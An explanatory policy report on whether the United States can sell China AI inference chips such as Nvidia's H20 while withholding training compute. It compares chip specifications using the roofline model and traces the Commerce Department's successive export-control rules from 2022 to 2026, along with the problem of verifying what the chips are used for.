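# Selling China Inference Chips While Withholding Training Compute

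## What does it mean to sell China inference chips but not training chips?

The H20 is an artificial intelligence (AI) chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, introduced in late 2023 for customers in China. US rules kept Nvidia from selling its fastest chips there, so the company cut the H20's processing speed to comply but gave the chip strong memory. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note on US chip policy, describes the H20 as ill-suited to building large AI models but ideal for running them. US officials later banned the H20 and then allowed it again. The dispute raised the wider question of whether the United States could let China buy the computing power to use AI while withholding the computing power to build the most advanced AI.

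### Training and inference

A model such as the ones behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The first stage, pre-training, has traditionally been the largest. Software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well.

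Inference is running a trained model to produce output, as a data centre does when a chatbot answers a question or an AI agent works through a programming job.

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip is a processor that does many of those multiplications at once. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected by fast links so they can work together on one job.

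A rough calculation shows why a large training run needs a cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations (single additions or multiplications). Nvidia's H100, a chip that US rules bar from China, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. One H100 would therefore need about 10¹⁰ seconds, or a little over three hundred years. Two thousand of them would need about two months if they split the work perfectly. The largest training runs have used many times more operations than DeepSeek-R1's.

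The chips also have to stay synchronized. Usually, each group of chips processes a different slice of the text and calculates how that slice would change the model's weights. The groups then combine their changes so that every copy of the model starts the next step with the same weights. If a model is too big for one chip's memory, several chips hold parts of it and exchange intermediate results within each step. A long run repeats this a very large number of times, and chips sit idle whenever data arrive late, so two thousand chips spread across separate offices would be close to useless for training.

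Running a model is a lighter job. The weights have to fit in memory, and not much else has to. A model with 600 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 600 gigabytes, which one server with eight modern AI chips can hold; plenty of smaller models fit on a single chip. Nor do different users' requests depend on one another. A company that needs to serve more people can start another copy of the model in another building, or another country, with no fast link to the first. (A popular service still needs an enormous number of chips in total. It just doesn't need them to behave as one machine.)

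### What the export controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the US controls on chip exports. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the bureau to ship advanced AI chips to China, which it can refuse. The controls also cover the equipment used to make these chips, as well as chips made in foreign factories that use American technology. The bureau's November announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as keeping others from exploiting sensitive technology in ways that threaten US national security. The rule closed a route Chinese firms had used to access restricted chips in third countries over the internet. Unusually, the announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

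Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy towards China in the Biden White House, explained the original reasoning in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Officials thought AI would probably keep improving as developers used more computing power, and chips were something the United States and its allies could withhold. They expected better AI to bring economic benefits and an advantage in cyber operations, battlefield decisions and military logistics. They decided to seek as large a lead over China as possible. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) recounts that before 2022, American policymakers had generally been content to stay only one or two generations ahead in key technologies.

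### A line drawn alone, or a bargain

The proposal to sell inference chips comes in two forms. In the first, the United States acts alone. It sets a performance limit and allows sales to China of chips that fall within it, either because they are slow overall or because they are strong at moving data to and from memory rather than at arithmetic. China makes no commitment about how it will use them. The H20 sales took this form.

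Supporters of selling disagree about how advanced the chips should be and whether that limit should change over time. Rhodium Group contrasts a "freeze-in-place" policy, which holds China at a fixed level, with a "sliding scale", which would allow sales of better American chips as Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, improves its own. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite reports that the Trump administration plans to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. They object that American chips of that age are still better than anything China makes. They would tie the limit to the best chips that Chinese firms can produce in quantity, and cap sales so that total US computing power stays around eight or nine times China's. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants sales to stop whenever that ratio falls below ten to one.

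A ratio of this sort does not really separate training from inference at all. It counts a chip by how much computing it can do, whatever the buyer does with it. The same goes for a rule about the age of a chip, as the case of the H200 shows. This is a more powerful Nvidia chip, and President Trump announced in December 2025 that China could buy it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that developers use it widely for both training and inference, and that most of the world's largest AI clusters depend on it and its predecessors. Selling H200s is therefore a policy of selling older chips, which is a different thing from selling inference chips, although the same people often defend both. (Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by November 2026, as ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported.)

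In the second form, the United States would relax its export controls to let China buy inference chips, and in return China would accept limits on training that the United States could reliably verify. This bargain is attractive because each government would give up something the other fears while keeping most of the everyday economic use of AI.

The plan by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute comes close to this. They want to prevent anyone from building an AI much smarter than humans before researchers know how to control it. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1's training used about four times the upper limit. Existing models would stay in use, so inspectors would first determine whether chips are running an old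 model or training a new one. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The draft would bind the United States as much as China. It mentions access to AI infrastructure as an incentive for other countries to join, but it does not offer China chip sales as relief. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

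Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and McGuire's host on the podcast, draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons could have civilian nuclear power if they did not build a bomb. Mallaby would help supply AI to any country that accepts a comparable condition. His condition concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, rather than the size of training runs, but the deal has the same structure. McGuire replies that if China has its own reasons to fear what such a deal would prevent, such as a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons, the United States need not offer chips in exchange for its cooperation. That seems right for dangers both governments already recognise. The argument also applies to a cap on training, but it is weaker there because China would have to give up something it plainly wants.

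Official talks have so far dealt with other matters. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the agreement to begin them in September. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) listed the topics as testing methods and a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Some advocates of dialogue want to keep chips out of it. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice without negotiating over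 export controls.

Washington has previously treated chips as something to trade, but not for limits on training. Rhodium Group notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested in 2025 that the renewed H20 sales were a concession for Chinese rare earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be no such exchange.

### Three premises

Whether Washington sets the policy unilaterally or as part of a deal, it rests on three premises: that inference chips differ from training chips, that the two uses differ in strategic importance, and that chips sold for inference can be kept from being used for training. The following sections test these premises.

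Inference chips and training chips do differ, but only by degree. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposed the H20 sales, agrees that the H20 is not particularly fast at training, and finds it faster than the banned H100 at inference. It also argues that the Chinese company Tencent may have trained a large model on H20s anyway. Some companies have gone further than Nvidia and designed chips specifically for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists Groq and Amazon products as examples, and cautions that making such chips inefficient enough at training may take further work. The policy's effect depends on how much extra time, money and electricity a developer would need to train on inference chips, and whether that would stop a rich company or a state.

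Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* presents the best strategic case for selling, though without fully endorsing it. In this argument, the controls were meant to stop China from developing frontier models (the most advanced of their time), not to hold back its economy. The H20 is a chip for "deployment, not development", so Beijing would take a ban as a sign that the aim had widened, and might respond drastically. Leicht cites Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, who said in Beijing in 2024 that the United States was not trying to hold China back. But McGuire, who worked on the policy, calls the H20's absence from the earlier controls an oversight. This is some evidence that the exemption for inference chips was less of a deliberate policy than Leicht's argument requires, though Beijing could still have seen it as one.

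Running models may also matter as much as building them. Rhodium Group describes inference capacity as a second bottleneck for China, and arguably the more pressing one, because the government wants AI in practically every industry. Mallaby doubts that a lead of three to six months in the best models matters much compared with how quickly a country puts its models to use. He says this to criticise the chip controls, but if he is right, it is also a reason to hesitate over selling China inference chips, because they supply the capacity he thinks is decisive.

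Chips sold for inference could still support training in several ways. A buyer could train on them directly. It could also move its inference work onto the new chips, freeing older or smuggled ones for training, which Leicht discusses as an objection to the sales. Inference can also help make a better model, because developers now use running models to generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning, as the Institute for Progress points out. In this last case, the buyer is still using the chips for inference, as the seller intended.

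A government that sets the limit alone relies mainly on the chip being poor at training to prevent its use for that purpose, whereas a negotiated deal needs someone to check. Current controls don't help much with this. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they assume that someone can verify after the sale who is using a chip and for what, but they don't provide a way to do it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts the possible checks by whether they establish where a chip is, who has access to it, or what it is doing. Most of the public debate about smuggling concerns location and ownership, but a Chinese company could keep every chip at its declared address, under its declared owner, and still train a frontier model on them.

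## What makes a chip better at inference than at training?

An AI chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. A model's weights usually sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor. Either the fetching or the arithmetic can limit the chip's speed, depending on both the job and the chip. Most of the difference between a "training chip" and an "inference chip" comes from which of these is the bottleneck.

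### Operations per byte

Engineers describe a job by its arithmetic intensity, meaning the number of operations the processor performs for each byte it fetches from memory. A chip has a matching figure, its balance point: peak operations per second divided by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can fetch per second. The roofline model combines the two to give the best speed a chip can reach on a job:

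*attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)*

On a graph, this is a line that slopes up to a flat roof. The processor spends part of its time waiting for data when a job falls below the balance point, so a faster processor wouldn't finish the job sooner. Faster memory makes no difference for a job above that point.

A model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process its tokens together and use each weight it fetches for all of them. If each weight takes up two bytes and is used for one multiplication and one addition per token, the chip performs one operation per byte for each token. A 2,000-token prompt therefore has an intensity of roughly 2,000 operations per byte.

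The second phase, decode, writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip must read all the weights again for every token. With a single user, it does about one operation per byte read. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the figure at one to two. *FengHuang* (2025) finds that for Qwen3, a Chinese model, decode needs about a hundred times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

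Pre-training resembles prefill because the training text already exists, so the chip can work on thousands of tokens at once and use each weight it fetches for all of them. *Compression Trinity* (2026) places pre-training under the flat part of the roof and decode on the slope. Processing speed therefore limits pre-training and prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode, at least when the chip serves few users.

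### Four chips compared

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link between chips | Balance point (operations/byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 37 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 295 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 206 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 140,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3,000 GB/s | 208 |

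Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of speed in US export controls. It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, in whichever number format gives the highest result. For Rubin, Nvidia's current top chip, that is a four-bit or eight-bit format rather than 16-bit.

All speeds here are "dense" figures. Nvidia often advertises "sparse" figures, which are twice as high because they assume the chip can skip half the multiplications when the model has zeros in the right places. Nvidia's H200 page lists the sparse figure of 1,979 trillion operations a second, while Lenovo Press lists both 990 and 1,979. The speeds in the H100 datasheet hosted by Cisco also need to be halved. For Rubin, Nvidia labels each figure dense or sparse. It now gives Rubin's bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s), although Tom's Hardware's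 *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* earlier reported 22 TB/s.

The H20's specifications are harder to check. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a would-be buyer who had found only unofficial specifications was told to ask the sales team. Secondary sources disagree, especially about the links between chips. The best evidence comes from people who run H20s. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the inference system at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. It lists 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips in the same server, against 400 for the H800, an earlier chip for the Chinese market. It also lists four network cards where the H800 has eight. So an H20 has fast links to chips in the same server and, in this set-up, slower links to other servers. Quoting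 only one of these figures gives a misleading idea of how well the chip suits a large cluster.

A later version of the H20 makes the cleanest comparison with the H200, because both have 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, but the H200 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) gives this H20's balance point as 31. The two chips should perform alike on a job limited only by bandwidth, but the H200 could be nearly seven times as fast in pre-training.

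The table also shows that "inference chip" is a relative term. Rubin has almost five times the H20's bandwidth and would easily outperform it at decode. The H20 stands out for how little arithmetic throughput it has relative to its bandwidth.

### Where the 20% comes from

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, which is too much for one H20 or H100 but fits on two of either. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the minimum time for one decode step as the bytes the chip must read divided by its peak bandwidth. Two H20s can together read 8.0 TB/s, so they need at least 17.5 milliseconds per token and can generate at most 57 tokens a second. Two H100s can read 6.7 TB/s, so they need at least 20.9 milliseconds per token and can generate at most 48 tokens a second. These figures ignore the time the chips spend exchanging data.

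The H20's bandwidth advantage is thus 19% (4.0 divided by 3.35). The Institute for Progress used a figure of 20% to argue for banning the chip, and took it from SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. That article appeared in November 2023, before the H20 had gone into mass production, and says "over 20%". Bandwidth accounts for nearly all of that figure, and the H20's larger memory could account for the rest.

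So the number is valid for decode with a few users, but people often wrongly quote it as though it covered inference in general.

### Many users and long prompts

A company running a popular chatbot groups users' requests into a batch, so the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch. With two-byte weights, a batch of 30 users raises the intensity of decode from one operation per byte to about 30. The balance point is therefore roughly the number of users at which arithmetic speed, rather than memory bandwidth, starts to limit the chip. That number is 37 for an H20 and 295 for an H100.

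For the same model and the same pairs of chips, the ceilings on total output are as follows.

| Users in the batch | Two H20s (tokens/s) | Two H100s (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 32 | 1,830 | 1,530 |
| 44 | 2,110 | 2,110 |
| 128 | 2,110 | 6,130 |
| 295 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

The H20's lead disappears at about 44 users, and in the largest batch the H100 is 6.7 times as fast, as it would be in training. These figures are simplified because they leave out the cache of intermediate results that the chip keeps for every token of each user's conversation and has to read at each step. Large batches need a lot of room for these caches, so in practice an operator would spread the model over more than two chips. Each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache the chip has to read per user. Long conversations therefore preserve some of the H20's advantage during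 decode.

Long prompts put the H20 at a disadvantage, though, because the chip has to read them before it can answer. Each prompt token takes 140 billion operations with this model, so a 10,000-token prompt would keep two H20s busy for at least 4.7 seconds and two H100s for 0.7. With a single user and a 500-token answer, the H20s finish in 13.5 seconds and the H100s in 11.2. If the prompt is only 1,000 tokens, the H20s finish first, in 9.2 seconds against 10.5. The two pairs break even when the prompt is about eight times as long as the answer. In a batch of 32 users, they break even when it is about a quarter as long, because batching lets users share each fetch of the weights during decode but doesn't reduce the arithmetic in prefill. The H20 is therefore poorly suited to an AI agent that reads long files and writes short edits.

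Measurements at Ant Group are consistent with this account. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on H20s using software that guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check the guesses together, which takes extra arithmetic but reduces reads from memory. For a batch of one, guessing further ahead raised output from 43 to 52 tokens a second per chip. For a batch of 32, it cut output from 675 to 554, because the chip no longer had spare arithmetic capacity. Increasing the number of requests per chip by 50%, from 32 to 48, raised output by only 6%. DeepSeek-R1 is very different from the model in the example, so the closeness of 32 to 37 means little, but the roofline model does predict this kind of change as batches grow.

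The model's design also matters, and Chinese developers can adapt it to the chips they can buy. DeepSeek compresses the cache in its models so heavily that, according to Meng and Pan, each byte read from it requires about 242 operations. That is just under the H800's balance point of 295 but far above the newer H20's 31. On a single H20, this part of decode is therefore limited by the chip's arithmetic speed, even with one user. Meng and Pan, who work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, devised a version that can also run with a less compressed cache. On eight H20s, this option produced 22 to 35% more output than the compressed one.

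They can also adapt the software. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) compares a server of the newer H20s with Nvidia's much more recent B300 on a model with 1.6 trillion weights. The B300 has about 46 times the peak speed (in four-bit arithmetic, against eight-bit on the H20) and 1.67 times the bandwidth. Yet for a single request, its fastest rate was 384 tokens a second, only 1.42 times the H20s' 271. The engineers had tuned the H20 software heavily for this test, while the B300 result came from someone else, so the gap may be a bit larger in practice. The engineers also used H20s for prefill, and 32 of them processed a million-token prompt in 44 seconds, which is slow for a chatbot but still quite usable.

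### Chips made for one phase

Designers can specialise chips for inference much further than Nvidia did with the H20. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) calls today's AI chips, which emphasise raw speed, a mismatch for decode and recommends work on memory and networks instead.

The most extreme example in production is the language processing unit (LPU), developed by the startup Groq, which licensed the technology to Nvidia in late 2025. An LPU keeps the weights in memory on the processor, where it can reach them much faster. Each LPU has 150 TB/s of bandwidth, about 37 times the H20's, but only 500 megabytes of this memory, less than a hundredth of the H20's total. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* puts a rack of 256 LPUs at about 315,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second. This implies a balance point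 of about 8 operations per byte, compared with 74 for the H20 in the same number format.

Getting that speed takes many chips. The 70-billion-weight model would fill 140 LPUs at one byte per weight, and at two bytes it would not fit in the fast memory of a whole rack. A common training set-up stores around 16 bytes per weight, because it keeps running totals for each weight as well as the weight itself, so training the same model would need more than 2,200 LPUs before counting any intermediate results. A rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary memory, but relying on it gives up the speed that is the reason to buy an LPU. Yet Techzine's figure implies a TPP of about 9,800 per chip, four times the H20's, so the official measure of speed makes the LPU look like a bigger concern than the H20 even though it is worse for training.

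Nvidia sells the LPU as a companion to Rubin, with Rubin chips processing the context and LPUs speeding up decode. In 2025, Nvidia also announced Rubin CPX, a chip designed for processing the context. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* describes it as a prefill chip with plenty of processing speed and cheaper, slower memory.

Huawei has split its range in a similar way. At its annual conference in September 2025, it announced two versions of its Ascend 950 built around the same processor. The 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems, has low-cost memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s. The 950DT has 4 TB/s, and Huawei intends it for decode and training. The split therefore separates the two stages of inference, prefill and decode, and groups decode with training. Training a large model also takes a lot of memory and fast links, so a chip with enough arithmetic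 and bandwidth will do well at both inference and training.

Operators who use different chips for prefill and decode have to move each request's cache from one to the other. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) identifies this transfer as the main obstacle, since it normally requires both kinds of chip to share a fast network. The paper proposes sending the cache over ordinary Ethernet between clusters, which is plausible for newer models because their caches are often about a tenth of the size. *PDD* (2026) considers separate data centres, where a transfer can take 1 to 20 seconds. It proposes keeping the earlier part of each conversation at the decode site, which can cut the traffic to as little as a tenth. If this works at scale, a Chinese company could do prefill on domestic chips in one city and decode on imported ones in another, and the H20's weakness with long prompts would matter much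 less.

### Reports of an LPU for China

An LPU would be the chip most specialized for inference that the United States could sell to China, and the press has twice reported that Nvidia was preparing to sell one. In March 2026, a Reuters story carried by The Standard in Hong Kong cited two sources who said Nvidia was preparing a version for the Chinese market. One of them said the chip was not downgraded and could work with other systems, and that Nvidia expected to have it available in May. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the story "totally false", according to an update in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version* (2026).

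In August The Information reported, citing two Nvidia employees, that small shipments would begin by the end of the year and that several customers had placed orders. AsiaOne's *Nvidia denies report it is rolling out China AI chip by year-end* (2026) quotes the company's reply that it was not selling LPUs in China at the time and had no plans for a "China-specific" one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* points out that this denial is narrower than Huang's. The Information had described an unchanged chip with software rewritten so that it could run beside processors available in China instead of Rubin, which US rules keep out. Such a chip is arguably not "China-specific". The denial rules out sales up to August but not later ones, although The Information also thought it unclear whether Beijing would let the orders go ahead.

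### What specialisation costs

Except for chips as extreme as the LPU, every accelerator discussed here can both train and run models, but a buyer who uses the wrong chip for a task pays more to do it. The Institute for Progress put the average price of an H20 at roughly $12,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues' price for 16 H100s works out to about $31,000 each. Matching the peak arithmetic speed of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, which would cost around $80,000. For pre-training, H20s therefore cost about 2.6 times as much as H100s for the same peak speed. For decode with small batches, they cost about a third as much as H100s for the same memory bandwidth.

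These ratios depend on 2025 prices and leave out electricity, buildings and networks. Including those would make training on H20s even more expensive, because the developer has to house and connect nearly seven times as many chips. Chinese companies also can't legally buy H100s, so in practice many buyers would be comparing H20s with smuggled chips or Huawei's. Having to pay two or three times as much would deter a firm that could buy any chip it wanted, but is much less certain to deter one that has no better chips to buy or has a government willing to pay the difference.

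## Where have US export rules drawn the line?

No US export rule has defined an inference chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets numerical limits on hardware, and Nvidia and its competitors design the best chip they can within those limits. Whether that chip is better suited to training or inference depends on which quantities the bureau limits, and the bureau has changed those quantities several times since 2022.

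| Date | What the limit applied to | What could then go to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Speed and links between chips, in combination | H800: full speed, slower links |
| October 2023 | TPP, and TPP per square millimetre of chip | H20: low speed, fast memory and links |
| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth, links, or the sum of the two | Chips with ordinary graphics memory |
| January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth | H200, if the bureau grants a licence |
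| November 2026 | Total TPP that a data centre abroad supplies to Chinese companies | Remote use of up to about 758 H100s |

### October 2022: speed and links

The first rule required a licence only if a chip scored at least 4,800 on the speed measure the bureau now calls TPP and its links to other chips carried at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip from 2020, met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 GB/s. The rule counted all of a chip's connections except those to its working memory, so memory bandwidth did not affect whether it needed a licence.

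This limit came closest of any US limit so far to separating training from inference, because it targeted the fast links that large training runs need. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but had links of only 400 GB/s. The slower links slowed training less than one might expect, because engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange one set of results while they calculate the next. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 H800s.

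The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the 2022 controls as a "calibrated approach" that targeted China's military modernisation and surveillance without unduly interfering with commerce. That explains why some chips stayed outside the controls, but it is weaker evidence that officials wanted China to have inference chips in particular.

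### October 2023: speed alone

A year later the bureau dropped the test for interconnect speed and required a licence to sell China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which effectively barred the A800 and H800.

It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. Without it, a Chinese company could have bought a large number of small, efficient chips, each under 4,800, and combined them into something as powerful as a cluster of banned ones. The limits below 4,800 therefore came in steps:

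- A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 faced the same controls as one above 4,800.
- A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6 fell into a milder tier, in which an exporter could notify the bureau and ship if it did not object.
- So did a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The H20 avoids all three. Its TPP of 2,368 is about 1% below 2,400. Nvidia makes it from the same piece of silicon as the H100, which measures about 814 square millimetres, but switches off many of the processing units, so its density is about 2.9. This wastes much of an expensive processor, but it lowers the density as well as the speed.

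Because the 2023 rule did not limit links or memory, Nvidia could keep both fast. In the roofline model, the rule lowered the flat part of the roof, which is peak compute, and left the slope, which is memory bandwidth, unchanged. The result was an inference chip, the H20, though the bureau had only set out to limit processing speed. This history fits McGuire's description of the H20 as an oversight.

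In December 2024, the bureau began to require a licence for HBM sold on its own, but it exempted HBM already packaged with a processor. Huawei therefore couldn't legally buy the memory for its own AI chips, while Tencent could buy H20s with similar memory attached.

### The supercomputer rule

Another rule from October 2022 looks at the machine a buyer is building instead of the individual chip. It requires a licence for a much wider range of chips, including ones below the limits above, if the exporter knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China. The definition covers a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the space is roughly that of 400 server racks.)

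These number formats come from scientific computing. AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer, so the thresholds are awkward to apply to AI computing. Unofficial specifications list the H20's 32-bit speed as 44 trillion operations a second, so about 4,550 of them would meet the definition of a supercomputer. At four eight-chip servers to a rack, they would fill about 140 racks, well within the definition's space limit.

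In principle, this could restrict large training clusters while leaving a company free to spread H20s over several cities for inference. But the definition doesn't depend on what the machine does, so a single large site used only to answer chatbot requests could also qualify. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, and Nvidia can sell servers to a Chinese company without knowing how it will arrange them.

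The Institute for Progress argued that Tencent's suspected training cluster of H20s very likely breached this rule. If so, the United States already had a legal limit on H20 training clusters in 2025 and was failing to enforce it.

### April 2025: memory bandwidth

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia disclosed this to investors a few days later and expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

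The bureau imposed the requirement in letters to individual companies, which it can do without publishing a rule. The numbers became public through Intel. The *Financial Times* reported that Intel told its Chinese customers a chip would need a licence if it had 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of bandwidth to other components, or 1,700 GB/s of the two combined.

This reversed the effect of the 2023 rule by restricting chips for high memory bandwidth, which makes them good at decode. The limit of 1,400 GB/s was about a third of the H20's bandwidth. Nvidia adapted again with its next chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, which used graphics memory instead of HBM. Reuters put its bandwidth at 1,398 GB/s.

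The Institute for Progress wanted lasting controls of this kind and proposed that the bureau either add memory bandwidth to its criteria for restricting chips or restrict every chip packaged with HBM. A bandwidth limit directly targets the bottleneck in decode, but the bureau would have to choose a threshold and revise it as chips improve. The HBM test is easier to apply, since an inspector can tell from a chip's design whether it has HBM. It would also end the odd treatment of Huawei and Tencent, but it would restrict slow chips that use HBM.

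Neither proposal would reliably cover Groq's LPU, which doesn't use HBM. A bandwidth limit would also have to count the memory inside the processor, but the limits in Intel's letter concerned DRAM, the type of memory that sits outside the processor and includes HBM. Limits on TPP would still restrict the LPU, but because of its arithmetic speed rather than what makes it unusually good at inference.

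The April restriction lasted about three months in practice. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences for the H20. The first licences followed in August, along with an arrangement for Nvidia to pay the government 15% of the revenue. The licence requirement remained, but officials became willing to grant licences. Lutnick defended the decision by calling the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip. His argument was based on how far behind the chip was, and it would apply equally well to an old training chip.

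### January 2026: the H200

The next rule followed the same reasoning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bureau previously presumed it would refuse a licence to send such chips to China if they exceeded the older limits. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

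The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, is well under both limits. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, is only just under the TPP limit. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both limits.

The H200 has more than three times the total processing performance (TPP) that required a licence in 2022 and 2023. Since it is as fast as the H100, two thousand of them could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in about two months. A policy of selling only inference chips would set a low limit on TPP and a high one on memory bandwidth. The January rule sets high limits on both, so it does not restrict sales to inference chips.

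The licence conditions cover training as well as inference. A Chinese buyer that rents out computing power, or its customers, must promise not to transfer "model weights trained on the AI commodities" to anyone not named in the licence application, unless the bureau agrees. This promise would be unnecessary if the buyers were only going to run models. The receiving facility must also control its customers' access for both "AI model training and inference". The promise about weights may be hard to keep, because many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, it would forbid that for a model trained on rented H200s.

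The other conditions concern quantity, verification and customers.

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total that US customers have received. The rule's summary refers to shipments and the regulation to aggregate TPP, but the two measures are equivalent for a single model of chip. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to half a million to China. The limit rises with American sales. It is also separate for each product, so it doesn't cap China's total computing power at a fixed fraction of America's, which the proposals from Moolenaar and from Phillips-Robins and Tan would do.

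Nvidia did not sell the H20 to American customers, so a cap of half its US sales would be zero. On a literal reading, a weaker chip made only for China couldn't qualify for the new policy, while the H200 can. The summary also limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared. That would exclude Nvidia's version of the LPU, which came out later in 2026, even though its TPP of about 9,800 is less than half the limit. In Rhodium Group's terms, the policy is closer to a freeze in place than to a sliding scale.

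The exporter must also certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for one. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect American access to chip production.

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips. It checks their TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and in-package memory capacity, though the rule sets no maximum for the last two. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. Its tests can show that a shipment contains the declared chips, but they end before the chips leave the country.

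After that, the policy relies on the buyer. The exporter has to describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and protect the site, and list any remote users from China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. Military and intelligence users may not have access. These checks all concern who uses the chips, and none covers Avellar and Grunewald's remaining question of what a chip is doing.

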